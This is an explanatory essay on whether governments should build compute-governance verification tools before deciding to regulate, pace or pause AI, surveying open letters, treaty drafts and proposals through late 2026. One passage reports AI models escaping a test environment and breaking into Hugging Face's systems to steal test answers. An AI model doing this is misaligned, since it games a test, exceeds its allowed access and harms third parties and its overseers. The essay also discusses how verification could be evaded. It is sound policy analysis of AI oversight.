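# Should the technical design of compute governance come before the decision to regulate or pause AI development?

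## The question of order, and the background it needs

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or information about it, to set and enforce rules on artificial intelligence. The strongest AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas or software. A government that may one day want to slow AI development this way could first pay engineers to build equipment that would show whether companies are keeping to a limit, then decide on the limit once it knows what the equipment can do. Or it could set the limit now, enforce it with inspectors and company records, and improve the equipment later. Building the equipment first may take years, and AI capabilities may advance a long way in the meantime. If the limit comes first and nobody can check it, only honest parties may comply, and the limit may collapse as soon as one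 of them suspects a rival of cheating.

### Compute and how to measure it

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, distinguishes two meanings of "compute". One is hardware, most importantly AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill data centres. The other is the amount of calculation a task takes, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The FLOP in a training run are like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second are like its speed.

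The compute in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the seconds they run. A cluster running at a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need about 29 days. So an inspector who knows which chips a company owns, and how long it has had them, can calculate, without reading the company's code, the most compute it could have used for training.

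Training builds or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model to produce answers or actions. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but the compute used for answers adds up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. Much the same chips can do both jobs, so a government that wants to stop training while leaving existing products running has to know which job the chips are doing. Checking this is called workload verification, and much of the dispute over order depends on how well anyone can do it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), a summary of the longer paper, points to one clue: clusters that serve customers need constant internet traffic, while clusters used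 for training usually read data stored on site. This may help with a company that has nothing to hide, but a company trying to conceal training could presumably fake the traffic.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

Most later work on compute governance starts from a 2024 paper by Sastry and eighteen co-authors, who argued that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties.

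Compute is detectable because frontier training needs a lot of it in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres for such clusters can cover several football fields and need building permits and grid connections. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, however, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because chips come in countable units with known speeds, while research talent has no comparable measure.

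In the supply chain, Sastry and colleagues found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. These figures date from 2024 or earlier and the market has changed since, so they are better evidence for the general argument than for any company's current share. The researchers rated compute "high" on all four criteria, and did not rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any.

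Each property is more limited than it first sounds. Satellites can find data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are doing, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers and no AI supercomputer. The amount of compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding system that beat human experts after training with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

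A fixed compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in three years with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth as much. The article concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that governments need a way to update it.

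### Regulating, pacing and pausing

Arguments about order often run together three decisions that need quite different tools.

Regulating AI means attaching duties to its development or release, which does not have to slow anyone down. California did this in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviews the law's first year. The European Union's AI Act also relies partly on a threshold, placing extra obligations on developers whose training compute exceeds a set level. For rules like these, a regulator mainly needs to know which companies are above the threshold and whether their reports are true.

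Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed several ways to do this. One of them, in *How to pace the US frontier*, would require each leading company to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. To enforce this, someone would have to track how each company divides its chips among different kinds of work, month after month.

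A pause, or halt, means not advancing the capabilities of the strongest AI systems, whether for six months or indefinitely. The AI Futures Project treats it as the extreme case of pacing, in which the share of compute for outside customers rises to 100 per cent. This is easier to check than a lower share because any frontier training breaks the rule, so inspectors don't have to argue about percentages. The group therefore starts its sequence with a temporary pause, as the simplest measure to enforce, and ends with its subtlest proposal, a cap on the risk each company may run.

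A pause, the harshest measure, may therefore need the crudest tools. The objection that the tools are not ready is incomplete until the speaker specifies which decision they are for and who is checking whom. A government can send auditors into companies on its own soil and punish those that lie. Two rival states have no such power over each other, so an agreement between them needs verification in the strict sense, meaning a way to check compliance without relying on trust.

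### What "technical design" can mean

"Design" is just as ambiguous. A device could, for example, sit on the cables between racks of chips and report whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Someone who wants its technical design to come first could be asking for any of three things.

The least demanding kind of design is a paper specification, which sets out what the device would measure, who would receive its reports and how it would resist tampering. A small team could write one while politicians debate, so putting this kind of design first need hardly delay a decision. But a specification would not prove much. In their summary, for example, Heim and colleagues described chips that could form fast connections with only a few others, which would make them poor building blocks for a giant training cluster. They added that such chips "do not exist today, but could potentially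 be developed".

A tested prototype is a device that runs on a real cluster and that skilled people have tried to fool. Building and testing one takes money, chips and a data-centre operator willing to help. A government can learn things from it that it couldn't learn from a document, such as how often the device misses a disguised training run, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether it leaks trade secrets. If "design first" means building and testing a prototype, any decision has to wait for a research programme whose length nobody can predict with confidence.

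Equipment counts as installed when it is in place across the relevant data centres, with staff to inspect and repair it. If the feature is built into the chip itself (a hardware-enabled mechanism), it spreads only as fast as new chips replace old ones. Companies also have little reason to fit monitoring equipment at their own expense unless a law or contract obliges them to. For a government to insist on installed equipment before it decides anything is therefore close to a contradiction, because ordering the installation is already a decision to regulate. The government could postpone only the decision on whether to use the equipment to slow or pause AI development.

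A tool's lead time, from the start of work to working use in the field, includes all of these steps, and some tools are further along than others. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies and governments were already piloting some ideas, while others still needed fundamental research.

### Four answers

Those who would build first want governments to fund and test the tools now and decide later whether to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington for something close to this in July 2026, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Those who would decide first want a limit now, enforced by whatever means exist, and expect the decision to draw money and talent into better tools. Those who would proceed in stages want to start with rules that auditors can already enforce and move to finer ones as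 the tools arrive. Those who would build nothing until the need is shown think that machinery for watching and restricting compute is itself a danger, partly because of the threats to privacy and the concentration of power that Sastry and colleagues list among its risks.

### From the pause letter to December 2026

The dispute reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that now has 31,810 signatures. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It also called on developers and policymakers to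 build governance systems "in parallel" with the pause rather than before it, including tracking of "large pools of computational capability".

The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of compute. The institute conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would help direct political will towards them. On that timetable, the minimum pause would have ended before the tracking system was ready, and a second pause would have started with little better means of verifying it.

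The leading labs did not pause, but the White House took up the idea of tracking. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in US policy. Companies had to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. No publicly known model had reached the training threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote a few months later. The order didn't slow any developer, but it gave the government information it would need to do more later, and in that respect it was a modest case of building first. President Trump revoked it on entering office.

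Legislators elsewhere had mixed success. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 followed the next year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington, describes how a federal government worried about overregulation came to oppose the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, although OpenAI had once called for licences for powerful models.

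Interest in a slowdown returned in the summer of 2026, after a run of large jumps in AI capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American industry leaders who had come to think that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Six companies then signed a voluntary White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September that the country would stick to self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that companies in the accord have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*,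 counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December. None has passed, and the United States still has no binding federal law on frontier AI.

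## The case for building the tools before deciding

Later in 2023, after no lab had heeded the Future of Life Institute's letter, the risk researcher David Manheim wrote in an essay called *What's in a Pause?* that he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause without clear criteria, buy-in from the parties and some means of monitoring them. Someone can share that complaint and still want a pause once those things exist. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies made a related complaint and asked the US government to address it.

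### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The employees published their short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an issue of his AI newsletter. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can easily predict how much that would speed up progress, they wrote, but capabilities might race beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", so society may need "the option to buy time". They added that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. They therefore asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

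The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that the signatories did not ask anybody to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

A GitHub user's copy of the signatory list from that evening (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. It includes 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The count rose to 1,224 within a day or so and passed 1,300 in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz found that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only big developer conspicuously missing.

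The list is better evidence about senior researchers than about the whole workforce. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signatures by LinkedIn headcounts. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those he counted at Google.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its June research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The Decoder's *Frontier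 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

### How people who disagree could sign together

Seventy signatories left comments, which akrolsmir's copy preserves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought governments might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".

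Hadfield and probably Sawyer would not have signed a petition to slow down now, and Gao would not have signed one declaring the present pace safe. All three could ask for tools, because someone who puts the chance of needing a slowdown at one in ten can want them as sincerely as someone who puts it at nine in ten. Sawyer wrote that he signed because, if anyone does attempt pacing, it would be better to have researched and planned it than to improvise in a crisis.

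Mowshowitz thinks the drafters achieved this breadth on purpose. They separated preparation from action, chose the word "pace" over "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. This made the statement vague. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that "much more clarity will be needed" on what the ability to pace would mean. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, welcomed the statement but thought it understated the danger. So the signatures show broad support for starting work, but a government can learn very little from them about what to build.

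### The argument step by step

The need to slow down may arise suddenly. If AI systems take over most AI research, fast progress could become unmanageable before governments agree on what is happening. A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The incident showed the signatories that a serious failure could arrive without much notice, though it proved nothing about runaway research.

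Tools take time to build. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment on the statement that pacing "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis", and that people must research, test and build the means for it before they need them. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring equipment takes three years from first funding to working use, and that the danger becomes obvious one year before governments want to act. If engineers start when the danger becomes obvious, the equipment arrives two years after governments want to use it. A government could safely wait for the danger to become obvious if the warning were longer than the time needed to build the equipment, so the argument depends on the warning being short, or on nobody knowing how long it will be.

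The next step in the argument is that no company or country will slow down for long unless it can check that its rivals are slowing too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that tested the statement's reasoning in an August 2026 report, compares this to nuclear arms control, where states often needed a way to verify an agreement before they would enter it. The statement's critics doubted this step. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. Some evidence supports him, since Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A company may well stop briefly to fix its own problems, but a slowdown long enough for rivals to overtake it is much harder to accept, and that is when it matters whether the company can check on them.

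If all three steps hold, the ability to slow down has to exist before anyone decides to use it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, drew that conclusion without taking a side on the danger. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he said he did not know "whether or when" deliberately slowing AI would be necessary, but did know that "we need a plan" for how to do it, and that not having one would be negligent. Something close to a paper specification would satisfy Ball, but Song wanted equipment that people have built and tested.

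Mowshowitz made the same case at greater length. Before the Hugging Face breach, he writes, he would have opposed forcing every lab to slow down, because the available tools were bad and the step would have been premature. He would still have started immediately on diplomacy, technical work and building government expertise, because "if that day comes, we won't have time". The breach made him think that this preparation was more urgent and that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its problems. He also favours some regulation that doesn't wait for new tools, such as requiring safety tests now and making any lab that fails them stop its frontier work until it passes.

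Another reason to prepare is that a government without precise tools may still act when the public is frightened, using whatever tools it has. This reason should appeal most to people who dislike slowdowns. IFP mentions a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also block every other use of the chips. Without better verification, IFP warns, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried in his comment that many slowdown proposals would put control of AI into a few hands. He signed because he thought a mechanism designed in a crisis was sure to be a bad one.

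### Staying neutral, or building in order to use

Everyone who makes this case wants engineers to start building the tools before governments decide whether to regulate or pause AI development, but some of them already have a firm view of what governments should do.

IFP found real evidence that companies are automating AI research, but judged that the case for serious risk, and for pacing as the remedy, rests more on qualitative argument. It did not think the automation seen so far justified intervention. Instead, it proposes a conditional rule. Experts would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, safety research or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

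IFP wants a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to make limits of this kind checkable. Industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would lead it jointly. The consortium would give research teams test clusters to work on and, if necessary, break. In one proposed contest, each team would run real AI jobs on its own small cluster under a mock agreement with the others. Teams could win prizes by breaking the agreement without detection, or by proving that another team had broken it. Later the consortium would build a pilot data centre to test whether the whole system works at a reasonable cost.

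*Radical Optionality* takes the same neutral approach but relies less on hardware. It recommends reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and secure channels between governments, all of which increase a government's ability to regulate without significantly hindering innovation.

MIRI wants the tools for a purpose it has already chosen. In its 2025 research agenda, it calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide, and expects this to lead to an internationally coordinated halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with a similar aim and takes most of its eleven mechanisms from earlier work by MIRI researchers.

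The button would consist of three sets of measures. Changes to chips would cap the operations they can perform, restrict how many can work together, or make them depend on a licence. A worldwide registry, with checks on buyers, would track chips from the factory to the data centre. Export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips reach the market. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that these measures depend on one another. For example, a cap on training would fail if a company could buy chips that no authority knew about.

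They also admit that some of the mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready for use, and they do not assume that the political will exists. They still want policymakers, chipmakers and labs to start planning together at once, citing a forecast that AI could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. But if the hardware takes longer than two or three years, a government that waits for it before deciding whether to regulate or pause AI development will not have acted by then.

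PauseAI, a campaign group, avoids part of this problem because it does not want to wait. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI writes that it would press the button today, but that "as of now we do not have a Pause Button". It gives governments five tasks:

1. Design firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, so that a chip needs a licence to keep working beyond a set amount of use.
2. Force chip designers to adopt it.
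3. Create an authority to issue the licences and hold the cryptographic keys.
4. Find out where AI chips are now.
5. Invest in hardware that resists tampering.

To impose a pause, the authority would presumably stop issuing licences, and the chips would stop working as their current licences expired. PauseAI adds that a pause button already exists in some ways, because ASML can disable its lithography machines remotely. But disabling those machines would stop factories from making new advanced chips, while the millions already in data centres would keep running.

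The two groups agree on some early work. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find out where other countries keep large amounts of compute, since checking declared data centres is of little use if a rival has undeclared ones. The groups disagree about mechanisms that can shut down a chip. These mechanisms give power to whoever controls them, and PauseAI's second task, like any order to install equipment, is already a decision to regulate.

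### What has to be true for this to work

The argument weakens if the tools are quick to make, or if a government can do without them. A government may not need them for domestic companies, because IFP thinks the threat of legal action could be enough. US officials showed some of this power in 2026. Nolan reports that they used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. These interventions concerned access to finished models, which is easier to observe than research inside a company. Still, they suggest the case for building first is much stronger for an agreement with China than for a rule that applies only to American companies.

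The tools also have to be useful under many different rules, because nobody knows yet which one a government will choose. Some probably are. IFP describes meters that would record signals such as a data centre's power draw, from which an inspector could infer what kind of job the chips are running. Inspectors could use the readings to enforce a ban on frontier training, or a rule limiting each company's research to a small share of its chips. IFP also describes spot checks, in which a machine re-runs a small sample of a data centre's jobs to test whether they match what the operator declared. Similar methods might let companies prove that they had not trained a model on dangerous virology data, a use unrelated to pacing. A chip with a fixed cap on its operations is much less adaptable, and would be the wrong purchase if a government later decided to regulate what models do rather than how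 much compute trained them.

Even an excellent meter would provide only one of the things Manheim asked for, a way to monitor the parties to a pause. Politicians would still have to agree on the criteria and persuade the parties to join. The economist Christian Catalini asked the signatories, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Verification is part of the answer, because it would let each side make its restraint depend on the other's, but it cannot make a government want an agreement.

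Finally, the case for building the tools first depends on someone funding the work. If nobody is building them, waiting only delays the decision. In August 2026, IFP found that barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. Most of the promising ideas had no working prototype, and no organisation had a mandate to make sure the tools would be ready.

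The hardware for testing prototypes costs little by the industry's standards. A top AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. The companies whose leaders signed the statement own thousands of such machines. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. IFP thinks charitable funders could also start the consortium without the government, but it expects official involvement to be crucial for bringing rival companies together and for knowing what an international agreement would need to verify.

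### What Washington did with the request

The signatories presented their request as an extension of existing policy, "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". They probably meant the voluntary review of AI models that President Trump ordered in June and officials launched on 2 July, which Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) describes. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Both measures deal with testing models, and neither would show whether a company or country was keeping to a slowdown.

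By September, industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face breach had convinced him it was necessary, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, supported his post. Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI as a contest with China and that his allies thought the companies' fears overblown or self-serving. The public debate had kept building the tools separate from using them for about six weeks. The administration might have paid for research as a precaution, but now it was arguing about whether to slow down.

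Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave much the same reply as Sinofsky. He said on television that companies that believed their technology was unsafe could simply stop without being forced. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays his remarks from Business Insider in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). Kratsios added that the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. He may have been right about American companies, but the signatories were asking for a way to check everyone at once, including companies in China.

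According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump announced the task force on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It is to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would coordinate federal work so that the United States leads in AI, but he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

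None of these announcements included money or staff for the tools the employees had requested, though agencies may be doing classified work on verification. Kratsios came closest to their idea of an international effort when he said the United States could have productive talks with China about avoiding shared risks. IFP had recommended in August that American officials use those talks to prepare verification measures.

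## The case for deciding first

David Krueger wants governments to stop AI development first and work out most of the rest afterwards, whereas the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools now and left the decision for later. Krueger is an AI researcher who helped set up one of the first government institutes for studying the risks of advanced AI, in Britain. He has since called many of the methods in use "silly", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. His new organisation, Evitable, aims to end the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every intellectual task.

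In his short essay *Stop AI*, Krueger divides plans for dealing with AI into those that try to keep people in control of it as it becomes more powerful and those that stop it from becoming too powerful. He thinks some plans for staying in control might work but none is good enough to rely on, so he favours an indefinite global pause. He and others who share this view have several reasons for not waiting until better tools exist.

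### Time spent on design

Krueger compares AI development to a train heading into fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. The people on board can't see the edge, so they can't plan to brake just before it. He thinks the measures on which AI progress looks smooth miss what people care about, and that a better learning algorithm could break the trend without warning.

Regulating or pausing AI development also takes time. Krueger expects the US government to need time to decide, more time to reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and still more to bring in the rest of the world. If a government spends three years on monitoring equipment before it opens negotiations, it adds three years to that total. Krueger objects to making diplomats wait for engineers, but nothing in his argument rules out both working at the same time.

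Waiting may also make a stop harder to enforce. MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend in a shorter conference paper. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. The smallest cluster of chips that inspectors need to monitor shrinks at the same rate.

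According to the draft, a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips is probably fairly easy to find, one with 1,000 may or may not be, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If the smallest dangerous cluster today has 10,000 chips, the smallest would have about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Much of the equipment that supporters of building first want would show what chips in a known data centre are doing, which does not help find a hidden one.

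The controls a stop requires could also change. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Once such a system exists, limiting training is not enough, because people could do the damage by running it. Governments would also have to monitor inference, which is more invasive and harder to check.

The draft said in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for automated AI research to matter much. A year later, the Institute for Progress found real evidence that companies were automating AI research. A halt on training may therefore already achieve less than the draft assumed. This is a reason to avoid further delay, but it also makes it less certain that simple controls would be enough today.

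Some people in AI safety want to wait for a different reason. They would use a pause for safety research, and they want to pause as late as they safely can because more advanced models should speed up that research, both as subjects of study and as assistants. Krueger replies that they would need to know when AI becomes too dangerous, stop before then, and make sure that nobody removes the means of stopping in the meantime. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know the right moment, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the danger is decades away, because stopping now would then mean years of safety research on weaker models.

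### Settling the details afterwards

People often ask Krueger how long a stop would last, what anyone would do with the time, and how they would decide whether to resume. He answers that people in a burning house put out the fire before they discuss whether to keep living there. Then they check that it is out, find the cause and decide whether to use the stove again. People who disagree about the future of AI could still agree to stop, and Krueger thinks everyone should have a say in what follows. His own priority for the time gained is social reform, such as a right to speak to a human when dealing with a large company.

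The comparison to a fire works better for questions about what comes after a stop than for how to enforce one, since people fighting a fire still need water. Krueger says he also has an answer to the enforcement question, but admits that many details remain to be worked out. He doubts that anyone will really know how to stop AI until the major powers make it a priority and are willing to accept large sacrifices.

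He is probably right about some of the details. The design of an inspection depends on what the United States and China would let foreign inspectors see, and neither government has much reason to settle that for an agreement it is not seeking. The MIRI draft cites the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which left the specifics of inspections to later arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the treaty's negotiators could leave those details for later partly because the agency already existed, having been founded more than a decade before the treaty took effect, and AI has no equivalent inspectorate.

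The Future of Life Institute also put the decision before the details in October 2025, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited living scientists. In a poll released at the same time, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

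The statement gave conditions for lifting the ban but no means of enforcing it. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* records an objection from Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". A principle is easier to support than foreign inspectors in data centres. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Ball signed "Pacing the Frontier" nine months later because he wanted a plan, which was consistent with his objection.

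### A stop with the means at hand

A month after the superintelligence statement, MIRI published a draft treaty, an attempt at an agreement that would be uncomfortable to sign. The United States and China would lead a coalition governed by an Executive Council. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would act by unanimous consent, and a new technical body would track chips, monitor their use and update the limits. Other countries would join later. Members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facilities involved.

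The draft limits training by the number of operations it takes:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a new model, apart from authorised exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and modifications of existing models to 10²³. The training limit is a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report a training run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the treaty's limit. The treaty would forbid developers from repeating training runs that companies had finished years earlier, though people could keep using the resulting models. Scher and colleagues chose a low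 limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and better algorithms will get more out of the same compute.

To enforce these limits, governments would track chips. Within 120 days, they would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by the draft's calculation, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so governments could leave smaller owners alone. Governments would also monitor the factories that make new chips.

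Limits on compute would not work for long if researchers kept finding ways to need less of it, so the draft also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

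According to the draft, some of this could work almost at once, because governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, put inspectors inside them, and monitor chip production, which depends on a handful of companies. Gathering up the smaller clusters would take longer, perhaps because someone would first have to build space for them.

They leave other parts for later. Monitoring built into the chips, secure enough to use without inspectors on site, might take two to five years to develop, and fitting it to existing chips could take another year or two. Nobody has written the annexes that would define an AI chip or specify how to monitor a factory. They describe their numerical limits as guesses and do not know how hard it would be to monitor inference.

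The treaty is meant to be workable before these tools exist because operators must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot confirm are being used within the limits, and inspectors check that the chips stay off. A missing tool therefore makes the stop more expensive, since chips that could have served customers sit idle, but it does not let forbidden training continue. People who would build the tools first think nobody can slow down for long without them, whereas Scher and colleagues think better tools would mainly let people use more chips with fewer inspections.

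MIRI's researchers believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. MIRI is also less firmly in favour of deciding first than Krueger is. Its earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, put the "Off Switch" before the halt, and its summary of the treaty describes a gradual route that begins with transparency and research on verification. Krueger's preferred method depends even less on new technology. He has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips.

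### When a request for tools becomes a reason to wait

Nate Soares of MIRI wants AI development halted, but he welcomed parts of "Pacing the Frontier" and did not see it as a delaying tactic. In a clause-by-clause response that Mowshowitz reprints, he called the statement's request for tools "pretty decent" apart from the word "pace". He was glad that the signatories had admitted that automated AI research could run beyond human control and that society might need to buy time. He also thanked the organisers.

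Soares objected that the statement made the danger sound too mild. The statement opens by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts are really arguing over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent. He added that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He was harsher about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought treated AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care.

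Soares found the phrase "emerging risks" ambiguous. Readers would probably think of AI models breaking into other companies' systems, while signatories might mean machines replacing humanity. The references to security measures and oversight could lead readers to believe that ordinary precautions would contain AI that improves itself. He read the mention of "work already underway" as a pretence that the situation was under control. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

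Mowshowitz liked that wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He also read the mention of existing work more kindly, as an appeal to the White House. But a politician who reads in soft language that society may need an option to buy time can reasonably fund some research and wait for the results, while one who believes AI may be about to cause a disaster will want to halt development before the research is finished.

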